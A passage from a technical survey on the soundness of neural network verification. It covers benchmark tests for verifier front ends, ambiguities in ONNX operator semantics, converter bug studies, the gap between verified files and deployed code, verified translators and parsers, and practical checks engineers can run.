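- In ml4acopf, the network's second half calculates by how much a predicted power flow breaks the laws and limits of the grid, because VNN-LIB had no trigonometric functions.
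- NN4Sys replaces a tree of small networks, in which one chooses the next, with a single larger network trained for the benchmark.

If the added layer in the first benchmark had a wrong sign, every verifier would check the same wrong property. ONNX Runtime would also confirm any counterexample, because it runs the same file. Nothing in the reports suggests that these files contain mistakes, but the competition has no way to find one.

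The benchmark SAT ReLU comes closest to solving this problem. It is built from 100 logical formulas, 50 that can be made true and 50 that can't, each translated into a network and a property. Each answer is fixed before any file exists, so a test checks the writing of the files, the reading of them and the search together. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 instances and reported the expected 50 violations and 50 proofs.

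However, this test can detect only a narrow range of errors. All inputs have the same bounds, so a wrong input order would go unnoticed. The output condition is two comparisons joined by "and", so a parser that drops alternatives of an "or" would also pass. The networks in the original SoundnessBench have two classes, which reduces the output condition to one comparison. Neither benchmark provides much evidence about the errors that certificates are least able to reveal.

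### How large an error has to be before a test shows it

Zhou and colleagues also measured their benchmark's sensitivity by deliberately breaking two verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In one experiment on four small convolutional networks, they shrank the input region and the bounds inside the network by a chosen fraction, and looked for the smallest fraction at which either verifier wrongly "proved" a property.

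Every planted point lies within 2 percent of the edge of its region, so shrinking the region by slightly more than that removes the known violation from the verifier's query. Yet no false proof appeared until the region was shrunk by 26 percent, and on one network it took about 50 percent. This is likely because the verifiers had 100 seconds per instance and couldn't finish a proof even for the smaller region. In a second experiment, the authors made the verifiers skip a random share of their cases, and the first false proofs appeared when they skipped between 38 and 45 percent.

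A specification reader that made every input range a fifth too narrow could therefore pass this test on all four networks. On an easier network, the verifier would finish its proof, and the bug would matter because the proof would cover only part of each specified range.

### Is there a measured error rate?

The competition reports and SoundnessBench don't give an error rate for the front end, and their figures for wrong verdicts can't be converted into one. A single bug can cause many wrong verdicts. Two or three bugs probably account for the 39 hidden counterexamples that at least one tool missed, and the same line of code would have caused more misses on a benchmark with more average-pooling networks.

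The closest figure comes from a neighbouring field. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran general-purpose program verifiers on 912 problems with known answers, with the networks written as ordinary program code. About 3 percent of the verdicts were wrong, and most of the rest were inconclusive. These tools don't read ONNX or VNN-LIB files, so the figure shows only that mature verifiers make mistakes on neural networks often enough for a modest test to detect.

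A tool that gets every known answer right may still make errors on other queries. With an error rate of 3 percent, it would get 100 out of 100 right about one time in twenty, if the 100 were a random sample of the queries its users care about. Benchmark instances are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater.

Roy and colleagues criticise VNN-LIB 1.0 for its lack of a defined syntax, which also makes errors hard to count. If two parsers treat an unusual file differently, the standard may not determine which one is wrong. Version 2.0 makes it possible to count such errors for the first time.

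Fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of random inputs, would be a sensible way to start. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) uses it on verifiers for ordinary programs and finds inputs that crash the front ends of VerCors and other tools, such as Dafny and Viper. Crashes are harmless in that no one mistakes them for proofs, and the paper does not look for wrong verdicts. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes a fuzzer that searched for wrong verdicts and found soundness bugs in commercial programs that chip designers use to approve hardware designs. The vendors have since fixed these bugs. For neural networks, a fuzzer could generate small VNN-LIB files together with inputs that satisfy them, then look for tools that answer "unsat". It would take even less effort to take the bugs that developers have already fixed in their public code repositories and sort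 them by where they occurred.

The documented causes so far are an ignored operator setting, a faulty output routine and an unexplained failure at the handover to Gurobi. None of them is a misread property file, which gives some support to the first view. Its supporters can also argue that a faulty query leads to a false conclusion only if the property is actually false, and that engineers usually verify networks they have already tested. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* also expresses some doubt that bugs in verification tools are as dangerous as people claim. But verification exists to find tested networks that still violate their properties, and the tests described here provide little evidence of how a front end behaves on such networks.

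## Second point of dispute: is the verified file the network that runs?

A verifier that reads its files correctly proves a property of the network in the ONNX file, but engineers want to know whether the property holds for the program that controls the valve or steers the car. The difference between that network and the running program is the implementation gap.

Roy and colleagues keep the network out of the VNN-LIB text so that solvers work directly on a file engineers can deploy, and nobody has to trust a second copy written for the solver. George and colleagues see the export to that file as the step where what the network computes can change, because the result depends on the exporter, its version and the program that later runs the file.

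Which of them is right depends on what the engineers deploy. Suppose an exporter writes a slope of 0.01 for a Leaky ReLU that was trained with 0.5. If the car runs the ONNX file, it uses the same wrong slope as the verifier, so the proof holds for the car, although the car may drive worse than the engineers expected. If the car runs the original PyTorch model and the engineers exported the ONNX file only for the verifier, the proof is about a network that the car doesn't run.

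To compare two runs of a network under VNN-LIB 1.0, people use merged files that run only in a verifier. With version 2.0, a solver that supports several networks can work on the deployed file itself.

### What the file fixes

An ONNX file specifies the graph, the attributes of each node, the weights, their data types and the opset. Two programs that read the same file should therefore agree on which operator receives which numbers.

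The one exception for weights is a stored array that has the same name as a graph input. According to ONNX, such an array is only a default value, and a runtime may let the caller replace it. In the valve network, the second weight is −2 and the valve always stays shut. If the exporter also listed that weight as an input, and the controller's code supplied 0.1 instead, the valve could open into the forbidden range. A proof that used the stored −2 would not cover that case.

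The ONNX specification leaves open how a model is executed. A program may interpret the graph or translate it into source code, and a manufacturer may build it into hardware. ONNX's versioning rules describe operators as "abstract interfaces", a contract between a model's author and the programs that run it. The specification does not cover how a program chooses its code for an operator.

A program that reads an ONNX file can't assume that the file follows the specification. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a model does not run the official checker, and even a file that passes the checker may contain nodes that violate the specification.

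### The documentation for Conv

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the filter, over its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath and adds the products. ONNX's *Conv* page describes this in one sentence: the operator "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". The rest of the page mostly covers shapes and settings, which it specifies precisely.

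Take the input 1, 2, 3, 4, a filter of three ones, and a stride of 2. With automatic padding, the output has 4/2 = 2 numbers, which requires one extra zero. The setting SAME_UPPER puts the zero at the end and SAME_LOWER puts it at the beginning:

```
SAME_UPPER:   1 + 2 + 3 = 6      3 + 4 + 0 = 7
SAME_LOWER:   0 + 1 + 2 = 3      2 + 3 + 4 = 9
```

If two file readers disagree here, the text determines which one is wrong. Version 1 of the operator was less clear because it only required the output size to "match the input", which could mean four outputs with a stride of 2. Version 11 added the formula that divides by the stride.

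The page has no formula for convolution. In mathematics, a convolution reverses the filter before multiplying, but machine learning frameworks don't reverse it. For the input 0, 0, 1 and the filter 1, 2, 3, the result is 3 without the reversal and 1 with it. The examples on the page don't show which version is meant, because all their filters consist of ones. Practitioners know the convention, so this omission probably causes few errors. But anyone defining Conv in a proof assistant has to take the definition from the frameworks.

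The page also doesn't define the order in which a program adds the products. As an earlier example showed, 32-bit addition can give 0 or 1 for the same three numbers, depending on the order. Fast programs go further and use different formulas. One well-known method, Winograd's, calculates an output of a three-number filter g from inputs d like this:

```
direct:     y = d₀g₀ + d₁g₁ + d₂g₂

Winograd:   y = (d₀ − d₂)·g₀
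              + (d₁ + d₂)·(g₀ + g₁ + g₂)/2
              + (d₂ − d₁)·(g₀ − g₁ + g₂)/2
```

The last two products also appear in the formula for the next output, so two outputs take four multiplications instead of six. Both formulas give the same result in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them differ. For the inputs 1, 0 and 100,000,000 and the filter 1, 0, 0, the direct formula gives 1. In Winograd's formula, 1 − 100,000,000 rounds to −100,000,000, the other two products add 50,000,000 each, and the result is 0. Inputs inside a real network rarely differ this much in size, so the two methods usually disagree only in the last digits.

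Runtimes may also fuse layers, for example by merging a convolution with the scaling that follows it. This produces new weights with their own rounding errors, but a verifier that reads the file uses the original weights.

### One operator with two meanings

Softmax turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing e^x for each score x by the sum over all scores. The difficulty is which scores belong to one list when the array has more than two dimensions. As the versions on ONNX's *Softmax* page show, the answer changed with opset 13:

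| | Up to opset 12 | From opset 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores that share one sum | All positions along the chosen axis and every later axis | Positions along the chosen axis only |
| Axis if the file omits it | 1 | The last one |

ONNX (2020) merged the change in September of that year to bring the operator into line with other frameworks.

Suppose a softmax takes an array of shape 1×2×2 with entries between −0.05 and 0.05, and the property is that no output exceeds 0.3. If the file omits the axis, the older rule normalizes over all four numbers, so each output is at most 0.27 and the property holds. The newer rule normalizes over each pair separately, so every output is at least 0.47 and the property fails for every input. A verifier that applied the older rule to an opset 13 file would therefore prove a false property.

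Such a mistake doesn't show up in ordinary classifiers, because they usually apply Softmax to a table with one row per input and one column per class, where the two default rules agree. The mistake has occurred in software that people use. ONNX Runtime's *[WebNN] Correct behavior of Softmax < opset 13*, a code change, corrects how the program's WebNN back end, which serves web browsers, computes Softmax for older files. Nothing suggests that VNN-COMP's replays of counterexamples use this back end.

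The opset in the file determines which rule applies, but verifiers often support only some opsets. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes an internal format that covers a subset of opset 13, whereas ONNX 1.20 had reached opset 25. A tool like this has to convert or reject files for other opsets, and the conversion is another step that can go wrong.

ONNX's versioning rules require a new opset for any change in what an operator means, except when clarifying an ambiguous text "to match prevailing implementation practice". If the text leaves a behavior open and most programs already handle it the same way, ONNX can add that behavior to the text without changing the opset number. This is sensible for a format already in use, but it means that an opset number doesn't identify one fixed text.

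Release 1.22 of ONNX shows how much such a correction can matter. It changes the order of two steps in the Attention operator. The soft cap limits every score to a range, say from −2 to 2. The mask sets the scores of forbidden positions to minus infinity so that Softmax gives them no weight. The new order applies the cap before the mask. In the old order, the cap raises minus infinity to −2, so with one permitted position at score 0 and one forbidden position, the forbidden one gets about 12 percent of the weight. A property such as "the output doesn't depend on masked words" would hold under the new order and fail under the old one.

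Softmax has a formula, but it only works as written in real-number arithmetic. One example on the page uses the inputs 10,000 to 10,003 and lists expected outputs of about 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. A program that followed the formula exactly in 32-bit arithmetic would get infinity for e^10,000, divide infinity by infinity and return NaN. Working programs avoid this, for example by subtracting the largest input first, so the expected outputs depend on a calculation that the formula doesn't prescribe.

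### How often conversion changes a network

*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) is the most detailed study of exporters. Its survey covered 92 engineers, about 42 percent of whom used ONNX. Of the 54 who answered a question about problems with ONNX, 32 had encountered problems, most often crashes and differences in performance between the original and the converted model.

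The study then classified 200 resolved bug reports, 100 each for the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters. In 112 reports (56 percent), the converter crashed. In 65 (33 percent), it produced a valid file that computed something different from the original. A crash leaves no file to verify, so only the second group can lead to a proof about the wrong network. Of these 65, 30 came from errors in number types or operator choice, 13 from faulty converter logic, and 11 from wrong array shapes. About three quarters of all 200 faults arose where the converter replaces each operation with its ONNX equivalent.

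These shares describe bug reports, not conversions. To see how often conversion fails, Jajal and colleagues converted 1,761 published models that existed for both frameworks, and 3,544 randomly generated ones. They ran each model before and after conversion and compared the outputs:

| | TensorFlow, published | TensorFlow, random | PyTorch, published | PyTorch, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,761 | 1,724 |
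| Converted and ran in ONNX Runtime | 1,221 | 263 | 1,372 | 981 |
| Output differed from the original | 9 | 220 | 11 | 100 |
| Share of those that ran | 0.7% | 84% | 0.8% | 10% |

The paper gives 9 percent for the random models because it also counts those that never ran. The last row is more relevant to someone who already has a working file, and it is reassuring for common architectures but alarming for unusual ones.

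The threshold makes the differences hard to interpret. The paper counts two outputs as different if any number in them differs by 0.0000001 or more. Neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers between 1 and 2 are about 0.00000012 apart, so in that range even the smallest possible difference counts. Some of the 320 differences in random models may therefore be harmless rounding. So few published models failed this strict test that the results also suggest the actual test may have been looser than the one described.

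The test can also miss errors confined to a small region of the input space, because it checks only some inputs. Jajal and colleagues ran the published models on sample inputs from the models' owners and the randomly generated models on 100 random inputs.

Jajal and colleagues' study gives some support to each side. It found only a weak correlation (0.34) between the size of an ONNX release and the number of bug reports that followed, which counts somewhat against George and colleagues' worry about changing opsets. Single operators did not explain the differences in output. But of the 320 random models whose output changed, 312 contained a sequence of operators that never appeared in a correctly converted model, and the converters' own tests contained few of these sequences. This fits the concern about export, because developers can test every operator separately and still miss errors linked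 to sequences.

The bug reports date from before 2023, so the shares may not hold for current converters. An engineer who verifies the exported file but deploys the original can compare the two in the same way on inputs from the verified region. This takes little time. Nearly a third of the respondents who described how they deal with ONNX problems already test by running the model.

### From the file to the processor

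Deploying the ONNX file itself avoids the question of whether export was correct, but a program still has to turn the file into calculations. Aviation engineers have looked at this step closely, because European guidance for machine learning in aircraft expects developers to show that the deployed model preserves the behaviour of the trained one. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, a study from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, distinguish four levels at which a description can define a network:

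| Level | What the description defines | What can differ if it stops here |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | Each operator as a function on exact numbers | Number types |
| SL1 | Number types, including what happens when a result is too large | Order of calculation, approximations of functions such as exp |
| SL2 | Every single addition and multiplication, in order | Which hardware unit does it |
| SL3 | Hardware units, registers and rounding mode | Nothing: the results agree bit for bit |

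They place ONNX at SL0, but note that some operator definitions lack critical details. The format records number types, but doesn't define what happens when a result is outside the range of its type. In signed 8-bit integers, for example, 127 + 1 is out of range, so one program may return −128 and another 127.

Even SL2 leaves room for differences. Many processors have a unit that calculates a·x + b with one rounding at the end, whereas separate multiplication and addition round twice. Let a and x both be 1 + 2⁻¹² and b be −(1 + 2⁻¹¹), all of which are exact in 32-bit arithmetic:

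```
exact product:     1 + 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻²⁴
two roundings:     the product rounds to 1 + 2⁻¹¹, and the sum is 0
one rounding:      the sum is 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006
```

If this sum goes into a ReLU, the neuron is active on one processor and inactive on the other. The compiler decides which version the program uses, and the choice does not appear in the ONNX file.

Valot and colleagues measured such differences for two networks that estimate an aircraft's weight and the loads on it. They exported both from Keras, a training framework, and ran them on an Intel server and on an embedded PowerPC processor. The table shows the largest difference from the trained model on any test input:

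| Deployed version | Weight estimator, 4,288 inputs | Load estimator, 2,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ONNX Runtime, server | 0.0000007 | 0.0000003 |
| 32-bit, generated C code, embedded | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point, server | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 10-bit integers, server | 0.03 | 0.1 |
| Largest difference the accuracy targets allow | 0.008 | 0.015 |

With 32-bit numbers, the differences are thousands of times smaller than the accuracy targets allow. The embedded code was compiled without optimisation, so an optimised build could differ more.

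How they produced the embedded code matters more for verification than the differences themselves. They always had to adjust the exported ONNX file before a code generator would accept it. No available generator supported the weight estimator's main layer type, so they rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a tool for safety-critical software. An engineer who verified the exported file would therefore have a proof about a related network, not the one in the helicopter. Verifying the adjusted file would be better, but the hand-built model has no such file.

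The method of Valot and colleagues suggests a way to close the remaining gap. They require the trained model to meet each accuracy target with a margin, and the deployed model to stay within a matching distance ε of the trained one. A verifier could likewise prove a property with a margin. If the valve must stay out of the range from 0.25 to 0.5, and the running program never differs from the file's exact function by more than 0.001, it is enough to prove that the exact output stays out of the range from 0.249 to 0.501.

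It is hard to prove that ε is never exceeded. Valot and colleagues measured it on test inputs and leave a sound proof to future work. Test inputs are typical, but a counterexample may need a very unusual input. George and colleagues report that Jia and Rinard showed in 2020 that attackers can exploit numerical error to refute claims that a network is robust. A proof in exact arithmetic may therefore hold for the mathematical function while the rounded program still gives a wrong label inside the verified region.

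### Who is writing a formal definition?

The ONNX Safety-Related Profile working group, also known as SONNX, plans to define a subset of ONNX precisely enough for safety certification. The group still had no release date in May 2026. In *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk, Jenn promised "initial results" and stressed that the group does not want to diverge from the existing standard.

Work in the group has since led to two papers for 2026 workshops and conferences, according to *Dependable AI*, a company announcement from Critical Software. One paper defines operators twice, once mathematically and once in implementation detail, and proves that the detailed version follows the mathematical one. C code can then be extracted from the detailed version. The other paper does the same for whole graphs, with a high-level definition that allows different executions and an implementation that is provably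 deterministic.

If those executions differ only in the order in which independent nodes run, they all give the same result, because each node waits for its inputs. Such a definition could serve as the network theory that VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves to be supplied, which needs exactly one function per model. People who write file readers could also prove their programs correct against it. But it would cover only the operators in the subset, and CAISAR's developers counted 193 in ONNX.

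TorchLean already has exact definitions for its own operators, as the fourth view requires. These don't define ONNX's operators, because a TorchLean convolution isn't guaranteed to agree with an ONNX one in every setting. George and colleagues also treat the graphics-card code that TorchLean can call as an unverified external interface. Defining a network in Lean therefore removes the export step, but fast execution still requires trusting the last step to the processor.

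The C code from the SONNX work could narrow the gap at that last step. A manufacturer with a small network like the valve's could run the verified code directly, though it would still have to trust the compiler and the processor. For a large camera network, that code would probably be too slow. Critical Software instead suggests that developers use it as a reference and test optimised programs against it. They would then at least know which result is correct when two programs disagree. Today they often can't determine that from the ONNX text.

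## Third point of dispute: can compilers and file readers be proved or checked on each run?

A compiler that writes a query and a program that reads one are both translators. Developers can prove a translator correct once, for every input. Or they can leave it unproved and check each output against its input, a method compiler researchers call translation validation.

Write S for the source, such as a specification or a network file, and φ for the constraints that come out. Condition (ii) from the first section, applied to this one step, gives a different theorem for each approach:

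```
verified translator T:   for every S:
                         if T(S) = φ, every violation described by S
                         gives a solution of φ

validator V:             for every S and φ:
                         if V(S, φ) accepts, every violation described by S
                         gives a solution of φ
```

The validator's theorem doesn't involve the translator, so developers can change the translator without changing the proof. But the validator has to run on every query, and it may reject some correct ones. If nobody proves the validator correct, it might contain bugs too.

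A validator can be much simpler than the translator it checks. In the crosswind example, the true position q is between −3 and 3 metres, the sensor error d is between −0.25 and 0.25, and the network input x satisfies 8x − 4 = q + d. Vehicle's compiler eliminates q and d and arrives at x ≥ 0.09375. A validator only has to confirm that this bound follows from the source:

```
q ≥ −3   and   d ≥ −0.25
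so   8x − 4 = q + d ≥ −3.25
so   x ≥ 0.09375
```

If the compiler supplied the weights for this sum, the check would use the same kind of arithmetic as the check at a leaf of a proof tree. If a bug had produced x ≥ 0.1, no weights would work, because q = −3 and d = −0.25 give x = 0.09375, which is less than 0.1. If it had produced x ≥ 0.09, the validator would correctly accept the query, which would be only slightly too broad. The validator would also have to match each alternative of the negated property to one of the queries. If the compiler omitted one of the car's two queries, one alternative would have no match.

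This approach suits steps that involve deduction, such as eliminating variables or tightening bounds. The second proof that Elboher and colleagues produce for a simplified network already works this way. Reading a file involves no deduction, so proving the file reader correct directly seems more sensible.

### A verified converter for Rocq

*Formalizing Piecewise Affine Activation Functions of Neural Networks in Coq* (Aleksandrov and Völlinger, 2023) describes two earlier attempts to bring trained networks into proof assistants. One used a Python script to convert PyTorch models for Coq (now called Rocq), with no guarantee that the result was correct. The other imported TensorFlow models into Isabelle, and someone had to show that each network had been imported correctly. This is manageable for one small network but tedious for a team that retrains every month.

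In *A Formally Verified Neural Network Converter for the Interactive Theorem Prover Coq*, Gummersbach, Völlinger and Aleksandrov (2026; presented at a 2025 symposium) describe what they call the first formally verified network converter for a theorem prover. They built it because a verification result applies only to the converted network.

The 2023 paper describes the source and target of the converter, which was then still in development. The source is an ONNX file. The target is a Rocq definition of the network as a sequence of layers, whose types contain their sizes, so layers that don't fit together cause a type error. A layer can be

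- the output layer, which passes its values on;
- a piecewise affine layer, meaning one that is a weighted sum plus a constant on each of finitely many regions, as ReLU is;
- any other function that Rocq can define on lists of real numbers;
- an unknown layer, for which evaluation fails.

The unknown layer is safer than a guess, but users have to state their properties carefully. The property "if the network returns y, then y is at most 0.5" is true of a network that never returns anything. The property should require that the network returns a value and that the value is at most 0.5.

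Aleksandrov and Völlinger described the converter as mostly written within Coq (now Rocq), with its "core functionality" verified, so at that stage the proof did not cover all of it. Rocq's own language also cannot open files, so an ordinary program has to read the file and pass its contents to Rocq. That program stays in the trusted computing base.

The target uses real numbers because Gummersbach and colleagues want to support proofs about gradients. The converter helps with export, but it therefore doesn't account for rounding in the running program. They claim only to narrow the gap between the two environments.

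Aleksandrov and Völlinger also prove a second translator correct, one that turns a network of piecewise affine layers into a single piecewise affine function. For the valve network, combining the two ReLUs gives four pieces:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Inactive | Active | x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 |
| Active | Inactive | x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 0 |
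| Active | Active | x₁ − x₂ = 0 | −2(x₁ − x₂) |

The regions overlap, and the definition requires a proof that the pieces agree wherever the regions overlap. They agree here because every output is 0. Rocq's built-in procedure for linear arithmetic can then handle each piece.

The theorem holds for networks of any size, but the result quickly becomes too large to use as the network grows. A layer with n ReLUs can have 2ⁿ pieces, which is more than 10³⁸ for the 128 ReLUs of a safeNLP network. Marabou's query avoids this by listing each ReLU as a constraint and leaving the splitting to the solver. A verified translator into that form would be more practical and probably easier to prove correct.

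### Reading Protocol Buffers

ONNX stores its files in Protocol Buffers, Google's binary format for structured data. In *A Verified Protocol Buffer Compiler*, Ye and Delaware (2019) built a generator in Coq that takes a description of a message type and produces a writer and a reader for it. They proved once that every generated pair is correct.

Proving a file reader correct is difficult because one message has infinitely many encodings. A message is a series of fields, each starting with a key that combines a field number and a storage type. In ONNX, the version of an operator set is field 2 of its entry, so version 13 is the two bytes `10 0D`. The bytes `10 0C 10 0D` give version 12 and then version 13, and mean the same as `10 0D` alone, because the last occurrence counts. A reader that stopped at the first occurrence would apply the old Softmax rule instead of the new one. Fields may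 also come in any order, and a list may arrive in several pieces. The theorem therefore has to cover every valid encoding, including ones the verified writer would never produce.

A correct reader of Protocol Buffers can still pass its result to a program that misunderstands it. When a number is missing, the format supplies 0. Flatten's "axis" setting shows how this can mislead:

```
the node has no "axis" entry                  ONNX's default applies:   axis = 1
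the node has an "axis" entry with no number   the format's default:     axis = 0
```

Writers that use version 3 of the format may leave out a number that equals the default, so the second case can occur in their files. Ye and Delaware's theorem would guarantee that the reader returns the right message in both cases, but only a second theorem, about ONNX, could guarantee that the verifier then uses the right axis.

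Ye and Delaware's subset of the format would also need extending to cover ONNX files. It has integers and strings but no floating-point fields, which they expect to be easy to add. Nesting is harder, because an ONNX graph can contain a node, such as "If", that contains further graphs, while their message descriptions are finite structures that can't refer to themselves. One workaround is to describe ONNX without inner graphs. The reader would then skip an inner graph as an unknown field, as the format requires, so the next program would have to reject any "If" node.

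A popular alternative to proving a reader against a separate description of the format is to prove a *round trip*, meaning that writing a value and reading it back returns the same value. *VUPER* (2026), a verified reader for a compact telecommunications format, proves an extended form of this consistency with the matching writer. The basic round-trip theorem alone would not be enough for ONNX. If the writer and reader both assumed that grids were stored by columns, the theorem would hold, but the reader would misread every file from PyTorch.

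Speed does not seem to be a serious obstacle. *Secure Parsing and Serializing with Separation Logic Applied to CBOR* (2025) describes verified C code for CBOR, another binary format. The Lean library *protobuf* supports more of Protocol Buffers than Ye and Delaware's does, including messages that contain messages of the same type. Its documentation lists tests and the official conformance suite but no correctness proof. TorchLean could use such a library to read ONNX files without the Python script, and someone could later prove that the parts it needs are correct.

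The property file is an easier target for proof. A VNN-LIB reader only has to preserve the assertions, so a proof about it can leave the network's meaning open. Roy and colleagues offer their Agda definition as a basis for machine-checked proofs about solvers and compilers. A correctness proof for the Vehicle compiler could use the same definition for the compiler's output. The existing proof about Vehicle's core language is also in Agda, so it could be connected to that definition without another translation.

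### Precedents from compilers and SAT solvers

CompCert is a C compiler whose main translation steps have a correctness proof in Rocq. In 2011, researchers tested C compilers with random programs and found that every one sometimes produced code that calculated the wrong result. CompCert's errors were outside the proved steps. Most were in the unverified code that processed the C text first, and a few came from an incomplete description of the processor's instructions. CompCert's developers later added a verified parser. An unproved program still generates the parser's tables, and a small proved validator checks them against the grammar.

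This supports the worry about front ends. However, CompCert's proof had a precise definition of C to start from, which took years to write.

cake_lpr, a checker for SAT solvers' proofs, goes further than Marabou's checker because its theorem covers reading the input file. If the program reports that the formula in a file is unsatisfiable, the text of that file describes a formula without a solution, assuming the operating system and processor behave as modelled. Other researchers have extended such proofs back to the original problem. For example, a Lean proof connects a theorem about hexagons among 30 points in the plane to the formula that a SAT solver refuted. For some graph problems, a verified program reads the graph itself and builds the pseudo-Boolean constraints, which are inequalities between sums of 0/1 variables.

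Networks with only two possible values per neuron come closest to these cases. Suppose a neuron outputs o = 1 if at least two of its three inputs are 1, and o = 0 otherwise. The constraints are

```
x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2o
x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≤ 1 + 2o
```

and anyone can confirm them by going through the eight possible inputs. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) works with networks of this kind, which suit SAT solvers, and notes that existing methods either scale poorly or are prone to soundness errors.

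Correct translation is harder to establish for ordinary networks than for SAT problems. A SAT file is a list of whole numbers whose meaning fits in one sentence, whereas ONNX operators still lack an agreed formal definition. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, the code accompanying a paper submitted to a 2026 symposium, covers a chosen subset of these operators as part of the SONNX effort. The proof must also specify whether the numbers are real or floating-point. If a translator reads a floating-point file into real-valued constraints, a violation caused by rounding may have no counterpart in φ, so the theorem about the translator must either include an error margin or explicitly cover only real-valued runs.

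File size is a problem mainly for readers that build a definition inside a proof assistant. A verified reader that runs as compiled code, as cake_lpr does, would avoid this because it could read the weights into ordinary arrays and pass them to a compiled checker.

### Checks that engineers can run now

Until such readers exist, a few inexpensive checks cover different parts of the path.

Engineers can print the query the solver received and compare its bounds, its output conditions and the connections between them with the written requirement. This catches a skipped assertion or a lost alternative of an "or". It also catches a missing negation or a wrong scale, provided they compare against the requirement and not just the VNN-LIB file. The output should have at least nine significant digits for 32-bit numbers and 17 for 64-bit ones. With six digits, a bound that the file reader rounded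 to 0.699999988 prints as 0.7 and looks correct.

For networks with thousands of inputs, a second parser has to compare the printout with the file. It should come from different developers, because a shared parser would make the same mistake twice. The printout can also match the file despite an error, if the reader puts X_1 in the wrong place and the printing code reverses the mistake. The printing code can avoid this by showing each bound beside the row and column of its network input.

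**Run the parsed network and the ONNX file on the same inputs.** This catches misplaced weights, ignored settings and wrong axes, but only if the inputs make them matter:

- Each input number should be different, since swapping two equal numbers changes nothing.
- Some inputs should make each Leaky ReLU negative, because its slope has no effect otherwise.
- If the network has a mask, some inputs should use it.

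Comparing the values inside the network as well as the outputs shows where the two runs first differ. Tests on random inputs can still miss an error that affects only a few inputs.

The check is especially useful when a tool first converts the ONNX file to another format. The blog post *TorchONNX* complains that programs for converting ONNX back to PyTorch leave users unsure whether the conversion worked. Its author calls conversion from PyTorch to ONNX flawless, which is too generous given the wrong outputs that Jajal and colleagues found.

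The comparison doesn't check the property, and it can't show which program is right where ONNX leaves the behavior unspecified. If both programs use the same faulty library, their results will match and the comparison will miss the error.

**Solve the input constraints alone.** An empty region has no solution, so this catches crossed bounds. If the region has several parts, each needs its own test. Suppose the property covers 20 to 40 degrees and 60 to 80 degrees, and the network receives (100 − T)/100. If a script gets the first range right but crosses the bounds of the second, it produces

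```
0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.8    or    0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.2
```

The whole condition has solutions, such as x = 0.7, but nobody has checked the network between 60 and 80 degrees. The test also misses any region that is wrong but not empty. Finding those regions requires the earlier comparison with an ordinary input.

**Tools should record a hash of every file.** Vehicle already does this for network and dataset files. A complete record also includes the specification, the VNN-LIB text, the parameter values and the tool versions. Large ONNX models often keep their weights in separate files, which need their own hashes. Otherwise, someone could replace the weights without changing the main file's hash.

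Comparing hashes detects an outdated verdict, a retrained network or a property paired with the wrong model, but it can't show that any of the files was correct. It can also raise false alarms, because Protocol Buffers allows a program to save the same network with its fields in a different order, which changes the hash. Rerunning the verifier is then the safe response. To link the verdict to the product, engineers also have to hash the model file on the device. If the manufacturer has converted the network to C code, the device has no ONNX file to hash.
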